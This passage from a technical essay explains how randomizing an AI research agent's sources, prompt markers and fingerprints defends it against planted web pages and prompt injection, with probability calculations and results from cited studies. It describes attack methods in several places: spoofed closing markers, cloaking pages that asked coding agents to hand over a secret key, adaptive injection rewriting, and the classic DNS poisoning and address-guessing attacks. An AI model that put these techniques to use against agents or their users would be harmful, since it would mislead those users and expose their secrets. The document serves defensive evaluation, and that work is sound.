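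Patrol theory applies more directly to a program that checks pages for tampering. *A Stochastic Surveillance Stackelberg Game* (John, Díaz-García and colleagues, 2023) studies an attacker who knows where the guard is and needs a certain time at one location to succeed. If every attack takes at least as long as a full round, a fixed round catches them all. Suppose a program checks one of ten pages each hour and a false edit must stay up for ten hours to do harm. A fixed rotation always finds the edit in time, while checking a random page each hour finds it in 65 percent of cases. If the edit needs only five hours, an attacker who knows the rotation can always avoid detection, while random checks catch 41 percent of edits. Since checking a page takes little computation, the operator can usually do better than either method by checking all ten pages every hour.

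Operators of AI agents can also run the controlled comparison that airports could not. They can plant harmless test pages in a sandbox, give the same questions to a fixed and a randomized version of the agent, and count how often each version retrieves the pages and changes its answer. This test measures exposure and its effects directly, but it can't measure how many real attackers the randomization would discourage.

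## Choosing what to randomize and drawing at random correctly

An operator who wants a less predictable agent first has to decide which of the agent's choices to randomize. Many of these choices can vary without changing which pages the agent reads, and randomizing them in that way barely hinders an attacker.

### Eight choices an agent can randomize

- Query wording. The attacker can no longer match a planted page to an exact query, and the agent sends a few weaker queries. The gain is usually small because a search engine often returns the same popular page for many phrasings, as Zhang and colleagues found. Asking a different question, such as which filters have had recalls, is more likely to bring up new pages than rewording the old one.
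- Search provider. A planted page now has to rank well on several search engines to reach every run. The agent sometimes gets poorer results, and the operator has to send users' questions to more companies.
- Source. This choice directly lowers the share of runs that read any one page, so it usually costs the attacker the most. The agent loses the difference in quality between its best source and the ones it draws instead.
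- Order of reading. The attacker can no longer count on a planted page being read first and shaping the later searches. The agent loses little, but the page still reaches it. Position matters a great deal to some older models. In *ReliabilityRAG* (Shen, Imana and colleagues, 2025), an undefended system using Mistral-7B answered 49 percent of questions correctly when a page with planted instructions came first and 12 percent when it came last. With GPT-4o-mini the last position did less damage than the first. In the SearchGEO tests of newer models, position made almost no difference.
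- Timing. The attacker can no longer place a short-lived edit just before a visit, but content that stays up is unaffected. The agent's information may arrive late.
- Number of lookups. The attacker cannot tell how many search results to capture. But a planted page at the top of the list reaches the agent anyway, and the agent misses more in runs with few lookups.
- Model. A page written to persuade one model may fail on another, but the agent becomes harder to test. Tossing a coin between Gemini 3 Flash and Claude Sonnet 4.6 would have let 15.7 percent of the SearchGEO attacks succeed, compared with none for Claude alone, so the operator should simply use the more resistant model. Switching helps only if the models have different weaknesses.
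- Which claims get a second check. The attacker can no longer rely on a particular claim going unchecked, while the agent keeps its best source and pays only for the checks. If the agent checks each claim with a probability of 20 percent and an attack needs five false claims, it will check at least one of them 67 percent of the time (1 − 0.8⁵). A single false claim escapes 80 percent of the time, so the agent should always check the claims that matter most. The check also has to use a different source, or it may find the same planted page.

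### Drawing three sources out of twelve

Suppose an agent decides by majority among three sources. If it always reads the same three, an attacker who corrupts two of them controls every answer. Now suppose the agent draws three sources at random from a pool of twelve for each run. The attacker wins only when at least two of the three are corrupted. If *b* of the twelve are corrupted, the probability is:

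P(attacker wins) = [C(*b*, 2) × (12 − *b*) + C(*b*, 3)] / C(12, 3)

C(*n*, *r*) is the number of ways to choose *r* items from *n*, so C(12, 3) is 220. The first term counts the draws with two corrupted sources and one clean one, and the second counts those with three corrupted. With four corrupted sources, the result is (6 × 8 + 4) / 220, or 23.6 percent.

Some agents list every product their sources recommend instead of taking a vote, so they may repeat a planted recommendation after reading a single bad page. The attacker's chance of success is then 1 − C(12 − *b*, 3) / 220.

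| Corrupted sources in the pool | Attacker needs two of the three | Attacker needs only one |
|---|---|---|
| 2 | 4.5% | 45.5% |
| 4 | 23.6% | 74.5% |
| 6 | 50.0% | 90.9% |

To win every run against the voting agent, the attacker would have to corrupt eleven sources instead of two. The random draw protects the other agent much less.

If the agent can easily look up more sources, a larger vote works better than a small random one, as long as most of the pool is clean. With four corrupted sources in a pool of twelve, the attacker's chance falls from 23.6 percent when the agent draws three sources to 15.2 percent with five and 7.1 percent with seven. If the agent reads all twelve, the clean sources always win the vote eight to four. Randomization is therefore most useful when reading the whole pool isn't practical. If more than half the pool is corrupted, reading more sources raises the attacker's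 chance.

The formula also covers only one decision, but a report may contain ten claims, each decided by a separate draw. If the attacker has corrupted two of the twelve sources for every claim, the chance that at least one false claim gets through is 37 percent. Pathmanathan and colleagues make a similar point about guarantees based on majority votes, which apply when the vote settles a single question.

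These figures assume that every clean source gives the right answer, but real pools are often worse. Shen and colleagues found that, for three sets of questions, an average of 19, 26 and 31 percent of the documents they retrieved through Google contained the correct answer word for word. The percentages were low partly because the documents were short search snippets that often cut off the relevant passage. If only three of twelve sources contain the answer, a random draw of three misses all of them 38 percent of the time. The operator should therefore test each source on questions with known answers before adding it to the pool.

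The sources must also be independent. Suppose the twelve pages belong to four publishers with three pages each. An attacker who compromises two publishers controls six pages and wins the vote 50 percent of the time, compared with 4.5 percent for an attacker who compromises two independent sources. The agent should therefore count this pool as four sources and draw publishers before it draws pages.

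### Drawing sets with unequal probabilities

The Stackelberg calculation usually gives each source a different probability of being read. When an agent reads several sources per run, drawing them one at a time in proportion to these probabilities produces the wrong frequencies. Suppose the agent should read two of four sources per run, with A in 90 percent of runs, B in 50 percent, and C and D in 30 percent each. If it picks the first source in proportion to these numbers and the second in the same way from the remaining three, it will read A in only 76 percent of runs.

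Systematic sampling, a standard method from survey statistics, gives the exact probabilities:

1. Lay the probabilities end to end on a line. A covers 0 to 0.9, B covers 0.9 to 1.4, C covers 1.4 to 1.7 and D covers 1.7 to 2.
2. Draw one random number between 0 and 1, such as 0.25.
3. Read the source at that point and the source exactly 1 further along. Here these are A at 0.25 and B at 1.25.

For three lookups, the probabilities add up to 3, and the agent also reads the source at the point 2 further along the line. If the sources stay in a fixed order, some pairs are common and others impossible, so an attacker who sees the agent read one source could guess the next. Shuffling the order before each draw makes the pairs less predictable without changing how often the agent reads each source.

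### ReliabilityRAG

ReliabilityRAG, the defense that Shen and colleagues propose, combines random draws with a search for documents that agree. It uses a document's search rank as a rough guide to its reliability, on the assumption that attackers find it harder to reach the top of the results. The basic version works on about ten documents and involves no randomness:

1. The model answers the question from each document separately. The software discards documents for which the model replies "I don't know".
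2. A small language model trained to detect contradictions compares every pair of answers.
3. The software finds the largest set of documents in which no two answers contradict each other. If several sets are equally large, it prefers the one with higher-ranked documents.
4. The model answers the question again, using only the documents in that set.

Step 3 may require checking every possible set. Checking the roughly one million sets for 20 documents takes milliseconds, but the number of sets doubles with each extra document. For longer lists, the software draws two documents in each of 20 rounds, and the model answers from each pair. The software then looks for the largest set of pairs whose answers agree. Each document is 10 percent less likely to be drawn than the one ranked just above it. In a list of 50, the first document has a 10 percent chance at each draw, the 25th has 0.8 percent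 and the last has 0.06 percent.

The basic version keeps exactly the clean relevant documents if the contradiction detector makes no mistakes and fewer than half of the relevant documents are malicious. Shen and colleagues prove that, with an imperfect detector, the chance of keeping a malicious document shrinks rapidly as the list grows, provided that attackers control at most a fifth of the list and the detector's error rates are low enough. They also simulated a detector that wrongly reported 5 percent of clean pairs as contradictory and missed 20 or 40 percent of real contradictions. The method remained reliable with up to about three malicious documents in a list of ten, or seven in a list of 20.

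The guarantee for the sampling version depends on *η*, the probability that a single draw picks a malicious document. A pair is clean with probability (1 − *η*)². If this is above one half, the chance that clean pairs fail to form a majority in *T* rounds is at most:

exp(−2*T* × [(1 − *η*)² − ½]²)

With *η* = 0.1 and 20 rounds, clean pairs fail to form a majority at most 2.14 percent of the time. An exact calculation puts this failure rate under 0.2 percent. But the top-ranked document alone accounts for an *η* of about 0.1. If an attacker controls the top two of 50 results, the limit on the failure rate rises to 38 percent, and with the top four there is no guarantee.

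The researchers tested the sampling version by making one of 50 documents support a false answer. The table shows the percentage of correct answers to 100 questions about recent news:

| Model and method | No attack | False document ranked 1st | Ranked 25th | Ranked 50th |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o-mini, no defense | 71 | 45 | 61 | 61 |
| GPT-4o-mini, RobustRAG | 66 | 63 | 65 | 61 |
| GPT-4o-mini, ReliabilityRAG | 77 | 64 | 75 | 76 |
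| Mistral-7B, no defense | 67 | 51 | 28 | 8 |
| Mistral-7B, RobustRAG | 51 | 48 | 51 | 51 |
| Mistral-7B, ReliabilityRAG | 72 | 66 | 69 | 72 |

Differences of a few points could be due to chance with so few questions, but ReliabilityRAG clearly preserved more accuracy than RobustRAG when there was no attack. It also handled long answers better, scoring 81 out of 100 on short biographies written by GPT-4o-mini without an attack, compared with 66 for RobustRAG. With Mistral-7B, the sampling version took about 1.3 seconds per question instead of 0.25.

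The search for agreement probably provided most of the protection, rather than the random draws. When the top document was false, the basic version, which used ten documents and no draws, answered 70 percent of the questions correctly with GPT-4o-mini, compared with 64 percent for the sampling version on the same questions. The comparison is imperfect because the two versions read different numbers of documents.

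Shen and colleagues also attacked the contradiction detector, which rarely treats "A or B" as contradicting "A", by planting an instruction to give both the right and the wrong answer. When the planted document ranked first, it survived the filter in 72 percent of cases, compared with 61 percent for an ordinary planted instruction. Accuracy did not fall, because the model usually chose the correct answer.

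Other attacks from earlier sections may be harder to stop. A comment recommending an invented restaurant doesn't contradict a page recommending a real one, so the detector wouldn't flag it. A popular forum thread can rank first and still accept comments from anyone, and ReliabilityRAG would draw it most often. Planted pages can also agree with one another, a tactic that *Cordon-MAS* (2026) tests against another defense. If only three of ten results contain the true answer, four planted pages that agree could form the largest consistent set. *RAGSentinel* (2026), a newer filter that looks for outliers among retrieved documents, also assumes an honest majority.

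### Why a language model should not make the draw

An agent told to pick a source at random may still choose predictably. In *The Illusion of Stochasticity in LLMs*, Gu, De and colleagues (2026) told three Gemini models to inspect one of four servers with equal probability, so that an attacker could not exploit the choice. If the draw were truly even, an attacker who picked one server would escape inspection 75 percent of the time. Over 1,024 separate calls per model, an attacker who knew the model's biases would have escaped 96.6 percent of the time with Gemini 3 Flash and 99.9 percent with Gemini 3.1 Pro and 3.5 Flash.

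When the probabilities are unequal, models tend to always choose the more likely option. In *Failure to Mix* (Yang and Zhang, 2025), models asked to answer "1" 49 percent of the time and "0" otherwise answered "0" almost every time. *Do Language Models Mix?* (Foster, 2026) found the same behavior in newer models. Across 960 replies per model, Claude Haiku 5.5 and Gemini 3.8 Flash always chose the more likely option, and GPT-6 Luna did so in all but six.

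This would ruin the two-source mix calculated earlier, in which the agent reads source A in 44 percent of runs and B in 56 percent. A model asked to make that choice would probably read B nearly every time. If a saboteur corrupted B, the agent would then score about −10 points per run, instead of the −1.11 that the mix guarantees.

The models usually understand the task. Yang and Zhang found that models worked out the right probabilities for a practical problem and then failed to follow them. *Large Language Model Failures from Hallucination to Homogenization* (2026) also describes models that correctly state a coin's bias but do not reproduce it. In the sample of reasoning that Foster read from a game that calls for mixing, Gemma 4 calculated the right mix in every reply and then argued for one option.

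Raising the temperature does not fix this. Yang and Zhang set it to the maximum for Gemini 2.5 Pro and saw essentially no change. Gu and colleagues suggest that training a raw model to be an assistant makes the bias worse. When asked for a random digit, the assistant version of Qwen3-8B put 66 percent of its probability on one digit, while the raw version put no more than 14 percent on any digit.

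Showing a model its past choices can correct how often it picks each option but makes the order predictable. In Foster's test of a fair choice between two options, all 48 of Gemma 4's ten-choice sequences contained exactly five of each option. Five of six models switched options in 80 to 99 percent of consecutive decisions, so an attacker who saw the last choice could usually guess the next one.

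### Methods that improve the draw

*String Seed of Thought* (Misaki and Akiba, 2025) has the model write a random-looking string first and then calculate its choice from it. For example, the model can add up the characters' numeric codes, divide the sum by the number of options and use the remainder. In tests on five models, including GPT-4o and DeepSeek-R1, the method reduced the gap between intended and actual frequencies, by a standard statistical measure, by 70 to 99 percent when the options had unequal probabilities or there were more than two. On a fair choice between two options, QwQ-32B did slightly worse with the method than without it.

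Training can also make a model better at drawing at random. In *Probabilistic Calibration Is a Trainable Capability in Language Models*, Baldelli, Kuriakose and colleagues (2026) trained 12 open models on examples of random draws. Sampling errors typically fell by a factor of two to four, but some models became worse at arithmetic. This method is mainly useful when nobody can list the options in advance, such as when an agent has to think of an unusual angle for a search.

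When the sources are on a list, an outside random number generator is simpler and more accurate. Zhao, Du and Wang reached a similar conclusion in *Large Language Models Are Bad Dice Players* (2026), which tested 11 models on 15 kinds of random draw. When each number came from a separate request, ten of the models failed every test. Foster gave six models a tool that returned a random number, and their average error in following stated probabilities fell from 15–19 percentage points to 1–3. Most of the remaining error was no larger than chance would produce.

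However, the models did not always use the tool when Foster let them choose their own strategy. In one version of the game, Gemini 3.8 Flash requested a random number in only 38 percent of decisions. The program that runs the agent should therefore make the draw itself and open only the selected source. This also prevents text on a planted page from influencing the draw.

The program should use the operating system's cryptographic random number generator. Many programming languages also offer a faster generator for simulations, but someone who sees enough of its output may be able to calculate what comes next.

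### Faults that undo a random draw

- Reused seeds. A generator started from the same seed repeats the same sequence. When Gu and colleagues let Gemini models write and run code for the draw, separate runs kept producing the same values, probably because the test environment fixed the seed. Telling the models to use the current time as the seed helped if they obeyed, but calls made almost simultaneously could still favor the same numbers. An attacker who knows roughly when a run started could also try each possible time. The operating system's generator avoids both problems. If auditors need to repeat a draw, the operator needs a new secret seed for every run.
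- A tiny pool. A long list may hide a small number of likely choices. ReliabilityRAG's weights spread over 50 documents, but about two-thirds of the draws come from the top ten. The min-entropy of one draw is 3.3 bits, the same as for ten equally likely documents.
- Draws that outsiders can see before the lookup. Some research agents show the user a plan before they start, and the user may be the attacker. An agent that draws three sources at once and reads them over an hour also gives an attacker time to edit the third. The program should draw each source just before opening it and keep the choice out of public plans and logs until the agent has read the page.
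- Fallbacks to one default source. Suppose an agent draws one of twelve sources with equal probability, but four of them block automated visitors and the program then opens its usual forum. The agent reads that forum in 42 percent of runs instead of 8 percent. An attacker might also cause the failures by overloading the other sites. The program should draw again from the sources that work, and stop if too few remain.

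The operator can detect most of these faults by counting how often the agent actually opened each source. In 1,200 lookups across twelve equally likely sources, each should appear about 100 times, and most counts should fall between 80 and 120. The forum in the last example would appear about 500 times.

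## Changing the agent over time and facing attackers who keep trying

A random draw protects one run, but an attacker who fails can try again on the next run and meanwhile learn how the agent behaves. A moving-target defense repeatedly changes a system's configuration so that what an attacker has learned goes out of date. Engineers have long used this idea to protect computer memory and the internet's name lookup system. In both cases, the protection depended mainly on how many possibilities an attacker had to guess among and whether the random numbers were unpredictable.

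### Moving a program around in memory

Many attacks on software make a program jump to code already in its memory, such as a library function that runs system commands. The attacker has to know the code's address. Address-space randomization puts the program's components at random addresses when it starts, so an address that worked on one computer will probably fail on another.

Shacham, Page and colleagues (2004) attacked this defense in *On the Effectiveness of Address-Space Randomization*. Their target was an Apache web server running on Linux, to which they had added a known type of flaw. On 32-bit processors the library could start in only 65,536 positions (16 bits of randomness), so the attack tried them in turn. A wrong guess crashed one of the server's worker processes, and Apache replaced it with another that had the same layout. A right guess made the connection hang for 16 seconds,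 which the attacker could detect. The attack took 216 seconds on average.

Changing the layout more often at most doubles the work of an attacker who is guessing it, which is equivalent to adding one bit of randomness. If the layout stays fixed, the attacker can cross off each wrong guess and needs about 32,768 guesses on average. If it changes after every guess, a wrong guess rules nothing out, and the average rises to 65,536. Frequent changes help more when the layout leaks in some other way, because the leaked address soon stops working.

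Adding positions works much better, because each extra bit doubles the number of guesses an attacker needs on average. 64-bit processors leave at least 40 bits for randomization. At the 2004 attack's rate of about 150 guesses a second, finding the right position would take more than a century on average.

Shacham and colleagues also considered limiting the number of guesses by watching for crashes. Anybody can take a server offline if it shuts down after one crash. If the server reacts only to ten crashes in a minute, an attacker can make nine guesses a minute and find the layout in about two and a half days. Blocking the attacker's network address fails against someone who controls thousands of computers.

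### Guessable numbers in DNS

DNS, the Domain Name System, translates names such as a bank's web address into the numeric addresses that computers use. A server called a resolver looks up names and stores each answer for a while. *Measures for Making DNS More Resilient against Forged Answers* (Hubert and van Mook, 2009) describes how an attacker who cannot see the resolver's traffic can still make it accept a false answer. The resolver accepts the first reply that repeats its question, appears to come from the right server, reaches the port (a numbered channel) that sent the question, and carries the right 16-bit query number. The attacker triggers a lookup and sends many replies with guessed numbers before the real reply arrives, which usually happens within a tenth of a second. If a guess matches, the resolver stores the false address and directs its users there.

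Many resolvers used the same port for every query, which left the query number as the main value an attacker had to guess. Hubert and van Mook calculated that an attacker with one second to act would have to send 42 megabits of forged replies per second for a 50% chance of success on the first attempt. An attacker who could keep trying for an hour, with a new opportunity every five minutes, needed only about 4 megabits per second.

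A resolver that has stored the genuine answer does not send another query until that answer expires, and this wait between an attacker's opportunities had seemed to be a safeguard. In 2008 the security researcher Dan Kaminsky showed that attackers could avoid the wait by attaching false records to replies about other names. Software makers responded by making resolvers send queries from random ports, so an attacker had to guess both the port and the query number, out of between one billion and four billion combinations.

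BIND 9, the most widely deployed open-source resolver, chose both the port and the query number with a weak random number generator. ISC, the consortium that develops BIND, warned in its advisory *Cache poisoning due to weak PRNG* (2025) that attackers could in some circumstances predict both. Ben-Simhon and Klein, who found the flaw, describe the attack in *DNS Cache Poisoning Like it’s 2006*. BIND used the same generator to shuffle the records in its answers, so anyone who requested a list of at least 23 records could work out from their order which number the generator had produced. Five such lists were enough to reconstruct the generator's internal state and calculate the next port and query number.

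On the researchers' own servers, the best version of the attack worked more than 94 percent of the time under heavy load, usually with a few forged replies. They also checked their predictions on four public resolvers without sending forged replies. On three of these, 83 percent of the simulated attacks would have needed at most four forged replies. ISC rated the flaw high severity, released corrected versions and knew of no attacks that exploited it.

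An agent could have the same fault if it used one simple generator both to pick sources and to shuffle something outsiders can see, such as the products in a public report. The cryptographic generator recommended in the previous section prevents this.

### Why planted pages are different

An agent that picks one of twelve equally likely sources has 3.6 bits of unpredictability, far less than the 16 bits that failed to protect Apache. Planted pages also stay in place, unlike wrong guesses at a memory address, which are gone immediately.

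Redrawing the agent's source frequently lets a persistent attacker succeed sooner but limits the damage afterwards. Suppose an attacker corrupts one more source before each run. If the operator secretly picks one source and keeps it, the attacker has to corrupt 6.5 sources on average to reach it. If the agent draws a new source for each run, the attacker first succeeds after corrupting about four, because each draw can land on any source corrupted so far. After that first success, the agent with the fixed source reads corrupted material in every run, while the agent that redraws does so in about a third of runs, a share that rises as the attacker corrupts more sources.

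Changing the agent over time is more useful when the attacker's material has to match some detail that changes with every run, such as the structure of the agent's prompt or the way its browser identifies itself.

### Varying the structure of the prompt

Developers often put outside text between two markers and tell the model to treat everything between them as material to work on. If the markers never change, an attacker can include the closing marker in the text, so that whatever follows it looks like an instruction from the developer. *To Protect the LLM Agent Against the Prompt Injection Attack* (Wang, Nagaraja and colleagues, 2025) proposed Polymorphic Prompt Assembling (PPA), which draws a pair of markers at random from a list for each request. PPA can also vary the wording of the instructions.

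For an attacker who knows the list but not the draw, the researchers estimate the chance of success as:

*P* = 1/*n* + (*n* − 1)/*n* × *r*

Here *n* is the number of marker pairs, and *r* is the average rate at which an attack succeeds despite guessing the wrong pair. With 100 pairs and an *r* of 5 percent, *P* is 5.95 percent. Extending the list to 1,000 pairs would lower *P* only to 5.1 percent, so further reductions depend almost entirely on how well the model adheres to the markers. The researchers used a language model to generate and refine candidate markers. Long rows of ordinary symbols with labels such as BEGIN worked best, while emoji markers never kept the success rate of strong attacks below 10 percent.

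They then ran 1,200 attack texts five times each against an agent that summarizes text:

| Model | Successful attacks | Most successful type of attack |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-3.5-Turbo | 1.8% | Faked end of the task, 4.8% |
| GPT-4-Turbo | 1.9% | Faked end of the task, 5.8% |
| DeepSeek-V3 | 4.3% | Role-playing, 10.0% |
| Llama 3.3 70B | 8.2% | Role-playing, 33.4% |

PPA takes 0.06 milliseconds per request, so it adds almost no delay. However, the researchers did not run the same 1,200 texts against one good, fixed pair of markers, so we cannot tell how much the random choice contributed. They took the attacks from earlier research, generated variants, and left attacks that adapt to PPA for future work. All four models are much older than those in use in December 2026.

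The formula assumes one guess per text. The researchers' final list had 84 pairs, so a text with ten different closing markers would include the right one 12 percent of the time. An operator could prevent this by adding a long random string to the markers for each request, the same remedy as moving from 32-bit to 64-bit addresses.

PPA does not address misleading evidence at all. A model that believes a fabricated laboratory result will believe it between any pair of markers.

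### Sites that recognize agents

A browser reveals its version, screen size, fonts, language and other details to the sites it visits. The combination, called a browser fingerprint, can be distinctive enough to identify a visitor. *A Whole New World* (Zychlinski, 2025) points out that agents are easier to recognize than people. Many connect from data centers, fill in forms instantly, or run on automation tools that leave a telltale property in the browser. Some companies, including OpenAI, publish details that sites can use to recognize their agents.

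A site can use these signs to show people an ordinary page and agents a different one, which is called cloaking. The attacker then doesn't need to predict the visit, because the site responds when the agent arrives. A user who later checks the cited page sees the ordinary version.

Zychlinski tested this on an internal website with software documentation. People saw the documentation, while agents saw a page with a request to identify themselves using a secret key stored on the user's computer. The coding assistant Cursor complied when running each of the three models tested, Claude 4 Sonnet, GPT-5 Fast and Gemini 2.5 Pro. This was a small demonstration with models from 2025, and it gives no success rate for current ones.

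Zychlinski recommends varying an agent's fingerprint but did not test the idea. Changing the browser's name, screen size and similar details should defeat a site that looks for one known combination. The attacker would then have to give up or show the false page to everyone, and people might report it. But new browser details do not hide a data center's network address or inhumanly fast typing. A mismatched combination, such as a phone's browser name with a desktop-sized screen, may make the agent easier to spot. Disguising an agent also conflicts with the practice of having agents identify themselves, and it does not protect against a planted forum comment that every visitor sees.

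How often the agent changes its fingerprint also matters. If a site recognizes 20 percent of the fingerprints an agent might use, an agent that opens ten pages there with a new fingerprint each time has an 89 percent chance of receiving at least one false page (1 − 0.8¹⁰). If it keeps one fingerprint for the whole task, that chance stays at 20 percent, but in those cases all ten pages may be false.

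The operator can detect cloaking by comparing the copy of a page the agent received with a second copy fetched through a normal browser and an ordinary network address. Legitimate sites also vary their pages by country or device, so the comparison should cover only the facts the agent relied on.

### One success or most runs

If an attack works with probability *p* on each independent try, the chance that it works at least once in *n* tries is:

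1 − (1 − *p*)^*n*

An attack that works 5 percent of the time has a 64 percent chance of succeeding at least once in 20 tries and a negligible chance of succeeding in most of them.

| Success per try | At least once in 20 tries | At least once in 100 tries | In more than half of 20 tries |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1% | 18% | 63% | Practically zero |
| 5% | 64% | 99.4% | Less than one in a billion |
| 20% | 99% | Over 99.9% | 0.06% |
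| 50% | Over 99.9% | Over 99.9% | 41% |

If a defense lowers an attack's success rate from 100 to 5 percent, an attacker who needs only one fraudulent payment will succeed after 20 tries on average. A supplement seller, who needs to succeed in a large share of runs, loses 95 percent of the benefit.

The arithmetic overstates the danger if the tries are not independent. An average success rate of 5 percent may mean that the attack always works on one question in 20 and never on the others. In that case, repeating a question doesn't help the attacker, but they can still succeed by trying new ones.

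### The case against randomized defenses

In *Randomness in ML Defenses Helps Persistent Attackers and Hinders Evaluators* (2023), Lucas, Jagielski and colleagues argue that designers should avoid randomness in defenses whenever possible. They studied programs that label pictures. An attacker alters a picture slightly so that the program mislabels it, and some defenses add random noise to every picture to disrupt these alterations.

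When a program uses new random noise each time, an attacker gets another chance to fool it by resubmitting the same picture. Lucas and colleagues call this the Nag Factor, after research on children who keep asking until their parents give in. A program that labels an altered picture correctly with probability *p* gets it right *n* times in a row with probability *p*^*n*. If the program uses the same noise every time, its answer never changes, and the attacker gains nothing by resubmitting the picture.

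They tested this on a defense called randomized smoothing, which labels many noisy copies of a picture and takes a majority vote. They made a fixed version by using the same random seed for every picture. The two versions should be equally accurate on the first try, but the random one became less accurate as the attacker kept trying. It did worse than the fixed version for every number of noisy copies tested, including the 100 that the inventors of the defense used.

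A second set of experiments tested whether keeping the noise fixed would help an attacker who knows the system and calculates the most damaging change to the picture. It made almost no difference for one defense, or for randomized smoothing once the program used about five noisy copies. The third defense, DiffPure, adds noise and then cleans the picture with an image-generating model. It labeled 88 percent of attacked pictures correctly with fresh noise but only 67 percent with one fixed noise pattern. Alternating between two patterns raised this to 83 percent, and using three worked as well as fresh noise.

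Randomness can also make a defense look stronger than it is. It disturbs the measurements that guide an attack, so an evaluator's attack may fail even though the weakness is still there. One published defense applied random transformations to images and seemed strong until other researchers included the same transformations in their attack.

An evaluator can test a fixed defense by trying many alterations of its input. Lucas and colleagues did this for a defense that already had a reputation for making its weaknesses hard to find. A single run of the standard attack found 63 percent of the pictures that at least one of their search methods could get mislabeled, while trying evenly spaced alterations found 95 percent.

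### When retries are costly or slow

The Nag Factor assumes that each attempt takes little effort and is safe for the attacker, and that one success is valuable. Lucas and colleagues also accept that randomness hinders attackers who can only query a system from outside. An attacker who plants evidence for an agent may face more obstacles than one who submits pictures, but also has one large advantage.

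Every user who asks about the topic gives the attacker's planted page another chance to work. Because the attempts come from other people's accounts, limiting how many requests one account can send does not stop the attack.

Failed tries can still expose the attack. Suppose that in some of the runs where the planted page fails to mislead the agent, the agent or a reviewer notices it and the operator blocks it for all users. If *d* is the chance of this after a failure, the attacker succeeds before the page is blocked with probability:

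*p* / (*p* + (1 − *p*) × *d*)

If an attack works 5 percent of the time, an attacker who keeps trying has a 34 percent chance of succeeding before being caught when the operator catches one failure in ten, and a 10 percent chance when the operator catches half of them. Without detection, the attacker would eventually succeed. Randomization is therefore more useful when the operator investigates suspicious pages and shares the results across runs.

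Each try may also cost the attacker money. An attack with a 5 percent success rate fails 19 times on average before it first succeeds, so if each failure loses the attacker a $50 account, the first success costs about $950. This limits attacks that need a new account or domain for each try, but not attacks that use a comment that stays up after a failed try.

Feedback is often slow as well. The attacker in the Apache experiment knew within seconds whether a guess was right, but someone who plants a false review has to wait for search engines to index each revision, and may learn nothing unless the review produces a sale. Guerra and colleagues waited 25 days after publishing their pages before testing them. Slow feedback hinders attackers who still have to improve their material, but matters little to those whose material already works some of the time. An attacker can also avoid part of the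 delay by testing drafts on a copy of the same agent.

Finally, the comparison with a fixed defense assumes that the attacker only repeats an attempt. If an agent always reads the same public forum thread, the attacker can look up that thread and succeed on the first try. Always using the same source is safer only if that source is hard to corrupt or the attacker cannot find out which one it is.

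Operators can combine the two approaches. Irreversible actions, such as payments, need a safeguard that works every time, such as human approval. Randomization is better suited to recommendations, where the attacker's benefit depends on how many runs go wrong.

### Attacks that adapt to the defense

Testing a defense with published attacks can make it look much stronger than it is. *AutoDojo* (Ma, Li and colleagues, 2026) introduces a benchmark that rewrites prompt injections for each defended agent. It starts with known injections and records how often each succeeds. A separate model, Gemini 3.1 Pro in the main tests, then uses these results to infer the agent's likely type of defense and writes a new injection. After six rounds, the benchmark returns the most successful new version.

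The simulated attacker cannot see inside the agent and learns only how often each injection worked. Ma and colleagues argue that this is realistic because a real attacker who redirects payments can count those that arrive but not those that fail. The benchmark scores each injection on several users' requests because a single success might be luck.

The researchers compared a standard, fixed injection with the rewritten ones. For agents running GPT-4o-mini, these shares of the attacks succeeded:

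| Defense | Fixed attack | Rewritten attack |
|---|---|---|
| PIGuard, which filters out injections | 0.0% | 28.0% |
| DataFilter, which removes them with a language model | 12.6% | 33.4% |
| ProtectAI, which filters out injections | 7.2% | 15.4% |
| DRIFT, which restricts the agent's actions | 2.6% | 6.4% |

More resistant models showed smaller increases. PIGuard's rate rose from 0 to 4.6 percent on Gemini 2.5 Flash, and DRIFT's rose from 0.3 to 1.5 percent on Claude Haiku 4.5. The benchmark covered ten defenses, but not PPA.

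Vague requests were especially risky. With PIGuard on GPT-4o-mini, 54 percent of rewritten attacks succeeded when the user told the agent to do whatever a document said, compared with 17 percent when the user specified the action and its details. An injection can pass as ordinary data if the user asks the agent to take instructions from it. A test that uses only precise requests would miss most of this risk.

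*The Web Doesn't Sit Still* (Wang, Liu and colleagues, 2026) applies the same principle to misleading documents, using a method called CREO. A model compares runs in which a false document worked with runs in which it failed, and rewrites the attacker's strategies accordingly. The defending agent's prompt describes the attacker's known strategies. The researchers ran three rounds on five models, using 100 questions from each of three test sets whose questions require several searches. They fixed the search settings and the order of results so that random variation in retrieval would not obscure the effect of a new strategy.

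They counted an attack as successful if the agent accepted the false evidence, or if it could not resolve the contradiction and gave no answer. In the first round, when the defender had no information about the attacker's strategies, 75 percent of attacks succeeded. In the second and third rounds, when the defender's information was one round out of date, 64 and 65 percent succeeded. When the defender had current information, 61 to 65 percent succeeded across the three rounds. AuthChain, an older attack that does not evolve, succeeded 56 percent of the time when the defender lacked current information and 38 percent of the time when the defender had it.

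Most of CREO's successes came from stopping the agent from answering. Without current information, agents accepted AuthChain's false evidence in 51 percent of cases on average, compared with 27 percent for CREO in the first round and 16 percent in the third. A seller who wants agents to recommend a product would therefore have done better with AuthChain, the older attack. An operator should count wrong answers and missing answers separately, and have the simulated attacker optimize for the outcome a real attacker would want.

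Telling the agent about the attacks helped some models far more than others. On one set of questions in the first round, it lowered the attacks' success rate from 69 to 16 percent on GLM-5.1 but only from 71 to 60 percent on Qwen-Turbo.

### Testing a randomized agent

An operator can combine these methods in a test that separates the effect of randomization from the weakness of a particular attack.

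1. Fix the randomness and confirm that the attack works. Use saved search results, fix the agent's draws with a known seed, and choose a case in which the agent reads the planted source. A model hosted by another company may still vary, so repeat the run at least 20 times. If the attack fails here, randomization cannot take the credit for its failure later. The operator should improve the attack or conclude that the agent resists it for another reason.
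2. Test several fixed choices. One fixed source may be unusually weak or strong, just as one noise pattern gave a misleading picture of DiffPure. This step also shows how a fixed agent would perform if the attacker knew its choice, which is the fair comparison for an agent with predictable habits.
3. Restore the randomness and optimize the attack over many draws. Give the simulated attacker the list of sources, the probabilities and the defense's design, but not the current draw. Let it plant material on as many sources as a real attacker could afford. Score each version on the same large set of draws and questions, because a version that works 5 percent of the time can easily beat a better one in a handful of runs.
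4. Freeze the best attack and run it on new draws and new questions. The winner of any search owes part of its score to luck, so its result from the previous step is too high.
5. Report the success rate per try and per campaign. A campaign is everything one attacker does within stated limits on time, money, accounts and feedback. Give the share of campaigns with at least one success and the average share of runs affected, since different attackers care about different figures.

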